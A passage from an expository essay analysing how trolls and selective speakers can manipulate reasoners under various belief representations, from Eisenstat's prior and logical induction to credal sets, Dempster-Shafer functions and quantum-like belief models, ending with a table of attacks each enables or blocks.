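Her credence in an undecided sentence also converges as the announcements continue. Suppose that nobody ever settles x and that μ(x) is 0.05. Choose a finite collection of sentences that includes x and leaves out sentences with a total probability below 0.00025. However many announcements she has heard, the probability that the process draws x before anything outside the collection is then at least 0.05 / 0.05025, or about 99.5%. When it does, whether it adds x to the list or discards it as contradictory depends only on the draws within the collection and on how the announcements connect its members.

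A finite collection has only finitely many combinations of truth values. Each announcement can rule out some of them but never bring one back, so at some point the announcements stop ruling any out. From then on, her credence in x can vary by at most half a percentage point. With a larger collection, the same argument works for any smaller margin.

The limit doesn't depend on the order of the proofs, because the same announcements rule out the same combinations in any order. A troll can therefore choose only which misleading proofs the reasoner sees early. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, her limiting credences are coherent relative to Peano arithmetic. No computable credence function is coherent in this sense, so no algorithm can tell her in general how close she is to the limit.

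### Wide bounds and no general laws

The bounds protect only a few sentences well. At most a hundred sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more under μ. For all but finitely many sentences, the permitted range is wider than 0.01 to 0.99, and the same is true for 0.001 to 0.999 or any closer limits short of 0 and 1. One reader of Eisenstat's result objected that arithmetic contains infinite families of sentences that seem alike, such as the successive steps of an induction, so it is unnatural to protect only finitely many of them. The bounds may also be useless against an attacker who only has to move the reasoner's credence past a threshold. If a mathematician will announce a discovery once her credence reaches 0.9, it doesn't help that the troll can't raise it above 0.98.

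Her credences within the range are still meaningful, because they obey the probability axioms relative to propositional logic and they converge. The bounds don't show that a troll can move her credence across the whole range. In the example with ten theorems, μ(x) is about 0.045, and the troll's ten proofs bring her credence only to 0.091.

A more serious objection is that a reasoner with this prior learns no general laws. However many announcements she has heard, she expects the next ones to come from μ, apart from those that would be contradictory. Even after the troll has proved a thousand sentences that begin "x implies", she doesn't expect another any more than she did before. Nor does she learn from patterns in mathematics. If a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each of its first thousand inputs, she has no more reason to expect one of those outputs on the next input, unless propositional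 logic connects it with the earlier results.

She is also wrongly certain that she will eventually hear either y or not-y, for some sentence y that has neither a proof nor a refutation in Peano arithmetic. As long as y is undecided, she gives each new announcement a probability of at least μ(y) + μ(not y) of being one of the two. She therefore gives probability 0 to hearing only theorems of Peano arithmetic forever, even if that is what will happen.

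In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Appel (2018) tried to add the missing ability to learn. The process now also draws small programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects a list of sentences within a time limit. In every round, the process picks a sentence s and checks which programs accept the list with s added and which accept it with not-s added. It chooses between s and not-s with probabilities proportional to the weights of the programs on each side, then drops the programs on the side it didn't choose. As the mathematician conditions on real theorems, programs whose rules don't fit arithmetic should gradually disappear, leaving those with correct rules. She could then learn propositional consistency as one rule among many.

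Appel argued only informally that this would work, and soon found a problem. A rule can reach a point where it rejects both s and not-s, and the process then has to drop it. The mathematician may therefore become nearly certain that a rule that has held so far will eventually fail. One possible fix is to let the process stop when a rule rejects both, and rescale the remaining probabilities. Appel reported that the credences would still be computable, though with very loose bounds on the time needed.

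### A limit on modelling the speaker

Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), argues that the difficulty is more general. He considers a listener who conditions on each remark a speaker makes and has four properties that all seem reasonable:

- Rich hypotheses: for any list of sentences that an algorithm could produce, she gives some positive probability to the speaker producing that list.
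- Trust: she is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true. He may select what he says, but he doesn't lie.
- Minimal consistency: her credences in a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- Computability: an algorithm can calculate her credences.

Demski argues that no listener can have all four. Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic. By the first assumption, the listener initially gave this exact list some positive probability, say 0.001, counting every way he could produce it. Her credence that he will keep to the list is 0.001 divided by the probability she initially gave to the remarks she has heard so far. As she hears more of the list, the denominator shrinks towards 0.001, so her credence approaches 1.

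When it passes 0.6, she has a credence of at least 0.6, for each theorem, that the speaker has claimed or will claim it, because every theorem is somewhere on the list. Since she trusts him, she has a credence of at least 0.6 in the theorem itself. By minimal consistency, she then has a credence of at most 0.4 in every refutable sentence. If her credences were computable, an algorithm could use them to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

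The argument applies even if the speaker works so slowly that the reasoner can predict each remark. Because she trusts him, predicting his future remarks gives her an opinion about every theorem at once. Demski called the result a "theorem or conjecture" and only sketched the proof.

One objection is that no real speaker is perfectly honest. Demski answered that the listener only has to consider perfect honesty possible for her credences conditional on it to be uncomputable, which is nearly as bad. She could refuse to give perfect honesty any probability, on the grounds that every observation is fallible. Demski didn't find this appealing but had no strong argument against it.

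The proof also seems to work with much less than perfect honesty. If she thinks each of his claims is at least 90% likely to be true, her credence is at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in every theorem and at most 0.46 in every refutable sentence, so an algorithm could still separate them. To avoid this result, she would have to trust him less and less as his claims became more complicated, as many people do when a stranger makes a long argument.

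Another objection was that she might be confident that the speaker is listing theorems but mistaken about which sentences are theorems. People are often in this position, but the model doesn't allow for it. If a hypothesis implies that the speaker will claim t, that claim has probability 1 given the hypothesis, whether or not anybody has worked out the implication. A critic also doubted that the argument has much to do with selected evidence, since the problem comes from reasoning about everything an endless process will produce. Demski largely agreed, and thought the argument was better seen as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. Eisenstat's prior avoids the contradiction only because it gives probability 0 to a speaker who announces only theorems of Peano arithmetic.

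The 2023 essay *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes a more practical case. Two camps each want to persuade the reader, and each includes some reliable sources who report only part of the truth. The reader doesn't know how reliable any source is. If she comes to believe one camp, she will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's sources not. The essay doesn't establish the impossibility in its title. One commenter asked for a mathematical statement and a proof, and another pointed out that readers can often check the original court rulings and scientific papers.

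### Credences as market prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical induction, in which the mathematician's credences are prices in a market and she no longer conditions one fixed credence function on everything she learns. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On a day when her credence in a sentence x is 0.5, anyone can buy shares in x from her or sell them to her for 50 cents each. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" publishes one theorem after another.

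A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It is efficient if the time its algorithm needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The mathematician is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This criterion is weaker than immunity to Dutch books, because a bookmaker who knows a theorem that the mathematician doesn't know can still win money from her.

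The definition of profit has to cover sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. *Logical Induction* therefore values a trader's shares in every world that propositional logic allows, given the theorems published so far. Suppose each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and a trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. The deductive process then publishes "A or B". At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is provable. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proofs, its prices would reflect provability instead of truth, and the prices of a sentence and its negation wouldn't have to add up to 1.

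*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Its algorithm lists all the efficient traders and scales down their trades so that none can lose more than a fixed budget. It then combines them into one trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n, it sets prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so its total gains always stay below $1. No single trader can therefore make unlimited profits, because if one could, the combined trader could too.

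The algorithm can always find such prices because the traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. If a trader buys x at 40 cents and sells it at 60, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once.

### Trolling a market

The existence theorem covers any computable deductive process, so the troll can be the deductive process. He can look at each day's prices before choosing his next proof, as long as he follows an algorithm.

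Suppose the troll tries to push the price of x below 0.3 and above 0.7 again and again. One trader buys a share in x whenever the price is below 0.3 and sells it when the price is above 0.7. It earns at least 40 cents each time and never risks more than the price of one share. If the troll could continue forever, this trader would make unlimited profits, which the criterion rules out. So the price of x must converge.

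The price can't converge to 0 either, unless the published theorems refute x. Another trader starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, this trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total, each worth $1 in any remaining world where x is true. By the same reasoning applied to not-x, the price can't converge to 1 unless x is provable. *Logical Induction* also shows that the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is at least a constant times 2 to the power of −k, where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. This bound resembles Eisenstat's lower bound, μ(x), but applies only to the limit.

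Unlike Eisenstat's prior, a logical inductor learns from patterns. If an efficient algorithm can write down a sequence of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. For the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to expect one of these outputs on the n-th input by day n, perhaps long before anyone can run the program on it. Similarly, if an efficient troll proves "x implies t1", "x implies t2" and so on, the inductor comes to expect each new theorem. Its credence in the general law that *every* output is 0, 1 or 2 may stay below 1. *Logical Induction* notes that no computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can approach certainty in every general law after seeing all its instances.

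Demski had concluded that credences good enough at predicting a troll would have to be uncomputable or incoherent, and a logical inductor's are incoherent except in the limit. On a given day, its credences in two mutually exclusive sentences may add up to more than 1.

For the same reason, a logical inductor doesn't respond to a new theorem by conditioning on it. The algorithm calculates new prices each day from the traders' strategies, the earlier prices and the published theorems, so today's price for x generally differs from yesterday's price for x conditional on today's theorem. One can still condition a logical inductor on a sentence s by dividing its price for "x and s" by its price for s. *Logical Induction* proves that the resulting prices also form a logical inductor, for a theory that includes s. This remains true if one conditions on a growing list of sentences that an efficient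 algorithm can generate, which might be a troll's implications. This result doesn't contradict the trolling theorems, because they concern a single credence function that somebody conditions on more and more theorems, while a logical inductor's credence function itself changes every day.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its later credences, roughly as van Fraassen's Reflection requires. Its present credence in a sentence, conditional on its later credence in that sentence being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. The exceptions are sentences that refer to the inductor's own credences, such as "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". The inductor's trust in its later credences supports Demski's view that an agent can trust a later self who responds to proofs other than by conditioning.

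### What can go wrong on a given day

These guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone sets all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23 and restores them on day 24, it still satisfies the criterion. Early prices can also be absurd without any interference. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which the price of "A and B" on day 17 is 0.12 and the price of B is 0.01, so the probability of A given B would be 1,200% if the definition didn't cap it at 100%.

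The proof that the algorithm works implies only a very weak limit on how often a troll can swing a price. Suppose the trader that buys x below 0.3 and sells it above 0.7 is the twentieth on the list and has a budget of $1. The combined trader gives it a weight of 2⁻²¹. The combined trader never gains more than $1, and the other traders can't cost it more than $2, so this trader's profit can never exceed 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million. It makes at least 40 cents from each swing, so the troll could still swing the price about 16 million times. This limit doubles for each place further down the list, and the trader would probably come much later in a list of all efficient traders.

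Even when the number of swings is limited, no algorithm can calculate a limit on how long they take. Suppose an algorithm could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price outside some margin after the day calculated for it. If there is no proof, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search will succeed. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory that can describe computer programs, so no such algorithm exists.

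A troll who knows that the mathematician has to act on Thursday may therefore only need her probability to be badly wrong that day. Eisenstat's bounds hold every day, but if μ gives her sentence and its negation a probability of one in a billion each, the bounds rule out almost no probabilities.

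## What changes if beliefs are represented in another form?

Eisenstat's prior and logical induction change how a reasoner arrives at her credences, but her beliefs at any moment are still a function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1. Other theories represent beliefs as a different type of object. Most of their inventors wanted to describe ignorance, limited memory or how people really think, rather than manipulation, but this choice also changes what one person can do to another's beliefs.

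### Yes-or-no beliefs

The simplest alternative is a list of the sentences an agent accepts, including everything that follows from them. For any sentence, the agent believes it, believes its negation, or suspends judgement. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the standard theory of how such a list should change, known as AGM. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) describes its main idea, which is that the agent accepts the new information and keeps as many of her old beliefs as she consistently can. To do this, she needs a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. She believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked worlds. When she learns a sentence, she comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where that sentence is true.

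Suppose Nora ranks her four worlds in the order of the probabilities she used to give them. A dry cellar with no damp report comes first, then a flooding cellar with a damp report, then a dry cellar with a damp report, and last a flooding cellar with no damp report. She starts out believing that the cellar is dry. When the planted surveyor reports damp, the most plausible world left is one in which the cellar floods, so she switches in one step to believing that it floods.

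Had she ranked the two worlds with a damp report the other way round, she would have gone on believing that the cellar is dry. Her list of beliefs can't represent her as slightly more worried than before, so gradual pressure either produces a jump or leaves no trace in what she believes about the cellar. (It might leave a trace in her ranking, but AGM says very little about how the ranking should change from one revision to the next.)

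AGM theory also assumes that an agent accepts whatever she is told, however little reason she has to trust the speaker. When two people contradict each other, she therefore believes whoever spoke last. If the rival says that the cellar floods and the seller then says that it doesn't, she believes the seller. If the rival then repeats his claim, she believes the rival.

Hunter's remedy is to filter each report through the speaker's expertise before the agent revises her beliefs. In his example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient trusts the doctor to tell worlds in which she is ill from worlds in which she is well, but not to tell diamonds from fakes. She therefore adds back every world that differs from the doctor's report only in ways the doctor can't be trusted to detect. This leaves her with "I am ill",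 and she keeps her belief that the diamond is real. (That requires her to find illness with a real diamond more plausible than illness with a fake one. The ranking Hunter gives treats the two as equally plausible, which would leave her undecided about the diamond.)

This stops people from using their authority in one field to support claims in another. It doesn't stop the planted surveyor, because Nora trusts surveyors to detect damp. Hunter deals mainly with expertise and says little about deceit. He also proposes measuring how strongly the agent trusts each speaker on each question, so that when two reports conflict, the agent accepts the more trusted one instead of automatically accepting the later one.

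### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have precise credences. When the agent learns something, every member conditions on it. Such sets are used mainly because evidence is often too limited to justify a single number. For example, someone might put the probability that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75, but would struggle to say why it isn't 0.7497.

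Another motive for using credal sets comes from Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. A credal set can give red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue any probability from 0 to 2/3, and an agent who dislikes unknown odds will then prefer both bets with known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain the choices by suspicion, since in real life someone who offers a bet on an unknown mixture may well know more about it than the person deciding whether to take it.

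Credal sets allow a strange new attack. Suppose Nora knows that a coin is fair, and knows nothing about a proposition A except that the coin doesn't affect it. Every member of her committee gives heads a probability of 0.5, but the probabilities they give A range from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen how the coin landed and knows whether A is true then truthfully tells her, "A if and only if heads".

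Take a member who gives A the probability a. Before the message, that member gave "A and heads" a probability of a/2 and "not A and tails" a probability of (1 − a)/2. The message rules out everything else. These two numbers add up to 1/2, so the member's new credence in heads is

(a/2) / (1/2) = a.

Since a can be anything from 0 to 1, Nora's credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. An agent with a single credence of 0.5 in A would stay at 0.5. (One with a single credence of 0.9 in A would move to 0.9, so the message isn't harmless to every precise agent either.)

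If the message is false, the speaker can truthfully say that exactly one of A and heads is true. Each member's credence in heads then becomes 1 − a, and Nora's credence still spreads over the whole interval. So he can produce this effect without lying, whatever the facts are.

The effect can cost her money. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and she values tickets cautiously, by the lowest expected payoff any member of her committee gives them. The ticket is worth $0.50 to her before the message and nothing afterwards, so the speaker can buy it from her for a cent. The damage may also be hard to undo. If a fairly reliable witness tells her that the coin landed heads, a member with credence 0.2 will move up, but members at 0 and 1 will stay where they are and the others will still fill the space between them, so her credence will still cover the whole interval.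 If A's probability had ranged only from 0.01 to 0.99, ordinary evidence could eventually have brought the members' credences back together.

Roger White argued that dilation shows credal sets to be irrational. Nora knows beforehand that her credence in heads will spread whichever message she hears, so by van Fraassen's Reflection it should be spread out already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that every member of the set obeys the expected-posterior rule. If a member assigns 0.9 to A, for instance, its credence in heads will move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. The two messages also leave Nora with different sets of functions, even though the interval for heads is the same. No member therefore violates Reflection, but Nora still can't use the rule to protect her ticket, because her own valuation of it is certain to fall even though its expected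 value doesn't fall under any member.

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, better explain why the message matters. They point out that dilation can't occur if the agent knows that the event and the message are statistically independent. In this example, heads is independent of A, but it is independent of "A if and only if heads" only for a member who gives A a probability of exactly 1/2. The message would be strong evidence about the coin to anyone who knew whether A was true, but Nora doesn't know whether it would favor heads or tails, so her uncertainty is reasonable. But Pedersen and Wheeler also ask whether an agent who expects dilation should pay not to hear the news. On the cautious rule, Nora should pay anything up to $0.50, whereas a precise agent who conditions never expects to gain by refusing free information.

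Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, uses a variant of the two-day Dutch book to argue that any agent with a credal set will act irrationally in some sequence of decisions. In one version, an agent who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Together they guarantee her $5, but considered separately each could have an expected value as low as −$10, so a cautious agent may refuse both. Several critics replied that some decision rules for credal sets forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The dispute is now about which rule is best, and an attacker will want to know which one his victim uses.

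### Caution and its price

The same caution can protect an agent from a speaker whose honesty she can't judge. Suppose Nora considers another house on the same terms as before. She gives flooding a probability of 0.5 and will buy only if that falls below 0.4. The seller's surveyor reports no damp. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the seller had paid him to say so whatever he found, her credence in flooding would fall to 0.24 and she would buy. If she has no idea how likely such a payment is and lets its probability range from 0 to 1, her credence in flooding after the report ranges from 0.18 to 0.5. She doesn't buy, because she prepares for the worst case.

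Caution fails against the rival buyer because planning for the worst, which makes people hard to talk into a risk, also makes them easy to talk out of one. When his surveyor reports damp in the original house, Nora doesn't know whether to trust him, so her credence in flooding ranges from 0.20 to 0.67. She plans for 0.67 and withdraws her offer, as the rival hoped. If she had instead given the rival's plot a precise probability of 0.5, her credence would have been 0.29 and she would have bought the house.

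Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed for agents whose world is too large to model fully, also makes agents plan for the worst case. Its belief states generalize sets of probability distributions, and this allows an agent to update without going back on her earlier plans. An infra-Bayesian Nora would keep her ticket when she heard "A if and only if heads", because for each member of her committee she keeps track of what she would have gained if she had heard the other message. If she plans to keep the ticket whichever message she hears, a member with credence a in A gives probability a/2 to hearing "A if and only if heads" and winning, and (1 − a)/2 to hearing the other message and winning, so the plan is worth $0.50 according to every member. If she instead plans to sell for a cent after "A if and only if heads", the plan is worth only half a cent according to the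 member with a = 1, so Nora refuses to sell.

Her updated state now includes payoffs from events that didn't happen, and those payoffs depend on what she values and how she would have acted. Because the state no longer describes only her beliefs, it is harder to tell how far someone has changed them. She still plans for the worst case, so an attacker can still talk her out of a purchase.

### Weight on sets of worlds

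Dempster–Shafer theory represents ignorance with a single function. An agent distributes one unit of weight, and she can put some of it on a set of worlds without dividing it among the members. Her degree of belief in a proposition is the total weight on sets that entail it. *Respecting evidence* (Smith 2022) gives the example of a detective with three male and three female suspects. If a witness saw a woman leave the building, the detective can put weight on "one of the three women did it" and none on any particular woman. With a probability function, he would have to divide that weight among the three women.

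Under Dempster's rule, an agent combines two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the weights of every pair of sets, one from each piece of evidence, and putting each product on the worlds the two sets have in common. The agent discards pairs with no worlds in common and rescales the rest. Smith shows that this rule prevents dilation. Nora's knowledge of the coin puts 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails, and the message puts all its weight on "A and heads, or not A and tails". Combining them puts 0.5 on "A and heads" and 0.5 on "not A and tails", so her degree of belief in heads stays at 0.5.

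Instead, her degree of belief in A rises from 0 to 0.5, and so does her degree of belief in not-A. Smith thinks this is right, because the message tells her something about A in a randomized way. If the speaker had written the truth about A on one face of a hundred-sided die and the falsehood on all the others, the face that came up would be false 99% of the time. The die example is convincing, but a fair coin favours neither answer. If Nora will pay up to her degree of belief for a ticket, a speaker who knows that A is false can use the message to raise what she will pay for a worthless ticket on A from nothing to $0.50, whichever way the coin lands. If she had started with a single credence of 0.5 in A, she would have paid that price without the message, so the attack only removes the protection that her ignorance gave her.

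### Scores for whole distributions

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a type of belief representation that includes both single probability functions and credal sets. A belief assigns every possible probability distribution a score that measures how badly the distribution conflicts with the belief. The scores range from 0 to infinity and must satisfy a mild continuity condition. The agent combines several beliefs by adding their scores.

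We can represent a credal set by giving a score of 0 to the distributions in it and infinity to all others. We can represent an observation E the same way, with 0 for the distributions that are certain of E and infinity for the rest. For a prior P, we score each distribution by its relative entropy from P. If we add the scores for P and E, the distribution with the lowest total is P conditioned on E, and its score is −ln P(E). This number measures how badly E fitted everything the agent believed. Ordinary conditioning discards it by rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

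The discarded number can reveal a crude attack. Suppose a surveyor inspects ten houses in Nora's street, and Nora thinks each has a 0.24 chance of a damp report, independently of the others.

| The surveyor's reports | Nora's credence that her cellar floods | Score kept by the new type |
|---|---|---|
| Damp in her house only | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| Damp in all ten houses | 0.67 | 14.3 |

Conditioning gives the same credence in both cases. But she would expect a score of 5.5 on average, so 14.3 suggests that something is wrong with her model of the surveyor. She can't tell from the score what is wrong. The whole street may be damp, or he may report damp everywhere. A large score is also a reason to be careful with anyone who offers a new interpretation, since surprising data made Pat easier for the broker to mislead.

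An agent with an ordinary credence function could also calculate P(E) before she conditioned on E. The new type only ensures that she keeps it. An attacker who knows about the score can keep it low, for example by having the surveyor report damp in Nora's house and one or two others. The new type is also much harder to specify because it is more general. People already struggle to specify one probability distribution over everything they care about, and here they would need a score for every such distribution.

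### Beliefs that behave like quantum states

Some psychologists borrow the mathematics of quantum mechanics to explain why people's judgements often depart from Bayes' rule. In the simplest version, an agent's belief state is an arrow of length 1 in a plane. A yes-or-no question has two perpendicular directions, one for each answer, and the probability of an answer is the square of the cosine of the angle between its direction and the arrow. When the agent learns the answer, the arrow turns to point in that answer's direction. Two questions can have different pairs of directions, and then she can't be certain of both answers at once.

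Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky illustrate this with a second-hand smartphone that costs €30. It is worth €100 to the buyer if its quality is excellent and nothing if it is standard. Her credence that it is excellent is 1/5, so she values it at €20 and won't buy it. The seller changes the subject and tells her whether celebrities use this brand. The directions for "glamorous" and "not glamorous" lie at 45 degrees to those for "excellent" and "standard", so the probability of "excellent" becomes 1/2 whichever answer she hears. She now values the phone at €50 and buys it. In the model, getting her to consider the question has the same effect even if she never learns the answer.

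An ordinary Bayesian would regard the answer about celebrities as irrelevant and keep her credence at 1/5. If she took it as evidence, her possible credences after hearing it would have to average 1/5, so they couldn't both be 1/2.

Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky prove that a sequence of such questions can move a person from any belief state to any other with a probability as close to 1 as the persuader likes, even if the persuader doesn't know the starting state. The persuader first asks a question that has the target state as one of its answers. If the wrong answer comes up, the persuader asks a question at 45 degrees to the first, then asks the first again, which now yields the target half the time. After N rounds of this, the chance of success is 1 − (1/2)^N, or 99.9% for ten rounds.

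He can also turn the arrow gradually. Suppose it starts at a right angle to the target, so that the target has a probability of 0. He asks n questions, each with a direction 90/n degrees further round than the last. The chance that the arrow follows at every step is

(cos²(90°/n))^n.

This is 25% for two steps, 78% for ten and 98% for a hundred. An agent who updates by conditioning could never leave a credence of 0. The bounds on an ordinary persuader also cover any series of studies, because the series counts as one larger signal. But a series of quantum measurements generally can't be merged into a single measurement of the same kind.

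Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky point out that the questions may be difficult or impossible to construct and that the listener may lose patience. The theorem also assumes that the persuader can choose questions at any angle, but the angles between real questions depend on how the listener thinks. A seller can mention celebrities, but he may not have a hundred questions that lead from one belief to its opposite in equal steps. If people's beliefs do work this way, the phone example is the more plausible danger because it needs only one question.

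### Beliefs that have to fit in memory

Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, study agents that have to compress their beliefs because they can't store a full credence function. The agents talk in pairs about somebody's honesty, and each agent lies with a fixed frequency. A listener stores her opinion of each agent's honesty as a curve described by two numbers, which act roughly as counts of honest and dishonest statements.

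After hearing a message, she should keep two possibilities in mind. If the speaker was honest, she has learned something about the person he described. If he lied, she should ignore what he said and think less of him. Her beliefs about the two people now depend on each other, and the curve for either may have two peaks. But she has to replace these linked beliefs with two separate curves of the standard shape. She chooses the curves that lose the least information, but Enßlin and colleagues note that the loss still leaves agents open to rumours, misinformation and self-deception.

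A simplified case shows how an attacker can use this. Nora has credence 0.5 that Bea is honest and, independently, 0.5 that Carl is. If Bea is honest, she tells the truth about Carl. If she isn't, she calls him dishonest whether or not he is. Bea now calls Carl dishonest. This rules out only the possibility that both are honest. The other three combinations remain equally likely, so Nora's credence in the honesty of each falls to 1/3.

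If Nora remembers all three possibilities, hearing Bea repeat the accusation doesn't change her beliefs, because Bea would repeat it in any of them. But if Nora remembers only the two numbers and treats them as independent, she counts every repetition as new evidence.

| Times Bea has accused Carl | Credence that Carl is honest, with full memory | Credence that Carl is honest, with separate numbers |
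|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/10 |

Suppose Nora then discovers that Bea is a liar. If Nora has full memory, her credence in Carl's honesty returns to 1/2, but if she keeps separate numbers, it stays at 1/10 because she no longer knows that her low opinion of him came from Bea. Bea's reputation also suffers as she repeats herself, but she may be willing to accept that.

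Enßlin and colleagues report that massive self-praise can convert a victim almost completely to the speaker's view of himself. Their agents try to detect lies. Some liars blush, and critical listeners distrust any message that differs greatly from what they already believe. Liars respond by estimating the listener's opinion and sending it back with a small change in the direction they want. The most sophisticated listeners therefore check whether a message is closer to what the speaker probably believes or to a slightly altered copy of their own opinion. Enßlin and colleagues call the game a toy model and warn that some of its effects may be artefacts of their choices. But the loss of information about where a belief came from doesn't depend on those details, and people with limited memories presumably suffer from it too.

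### When the meaning is uncertain

In all these types, a message has a definite content. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) lets a sentence's meaning vary from world to world. In its example, a friend looks at a fair coin and says "Heads". The listener assigns probability 0.6 to the friend reporting accurately, 0.2 to his always saying "Heads" and 0.2 to his always saying "Tails". His statement means that the coin landed heads if he is accurate, but it carries no information about the coin if he always says "Heads".

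By ordinary conditioning, the listener's credence in heads rises to 4/5. Bjorndahl also calculates the support for heads, meaning the probability that what she heard entails heads, which is 3/5. The difference is the probability that the friend would have said "Heads" regardless and the coin happened to land heads. Her credence that the friend is accurate is 3/5, but the support for that proposition is 0, because nothing he said entails it. Support therefore separates what a speaker's message establishes from what the listener adds by trusting him.

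Bjorndahl proves that this measure of support is always a Dempster–Shafer belief function. His framework also avoids counting repeated evidence twice. If the friend says "Heads" twice and the listener wrongly treats the statements as independent, Dempster's rule raises the support for heads from 0.6 to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. In Bjorndahl's framework, she combines what the two statements mean within each world. If the friend always says "Heads", the two statements together still tell her nothing, so the support stays at 0.6.

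A manipulator can also exploit uncertainty about what words mean. Suppose the seller says that the cellar has "never had a water problem". Nora is 70% sure he means that it never floods. Otherwise he means only that nobody has ever made an insurance claim, which she knows is true. If she conditions on his statement being true in whichever sense he meant, her credence in flooding falls from 0.20 to 0.07. The support for a dry cellar is only 0.65, so she can see how much depends on her reading of the phrase. A seller whose cellar floods can lower her credence in this way without saying anything false, and if she complains later, he can say that he meant the insurance.

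Her best defence, as with selected evidence, is to ask why he chose those words instead of saying that the cellar never floods. She can do this with an ordinary credence function, so the new type is mainly useful for the measure of support.

| Type of belief | Attack it enables | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no belief set | Reversing a belief with one report, or by speaking last | Gradual pressure too weak to change a belief |
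| Credal set | Spreading a precise credence with a true message; talking a cautious agent out of acting | Talking a cautious agent into a risk when she can't judge the speaker |
| Infra-Bayesian belief | Talking the agent out of acting by raising a bad possibility | Using dilation to make her abandon a good plan |
| Dempster–Shafer belief function | Repetition, if she treats the repeats as independent | Dilation of her belief about a fair coin |
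| Score for every distribution | Fabrications designed to fit her model | Crude fabrications, if she checks the score |
| Quantum-like state | Steering her to any belief with a series of questions | None of those discussed here |
| Compressed belief | Repetition, and smears that survive the exposure of their source | None of those discussed here |
| Uncertain meaning | Ambiguous wording that is true in one sense | Gaining support by repetition |
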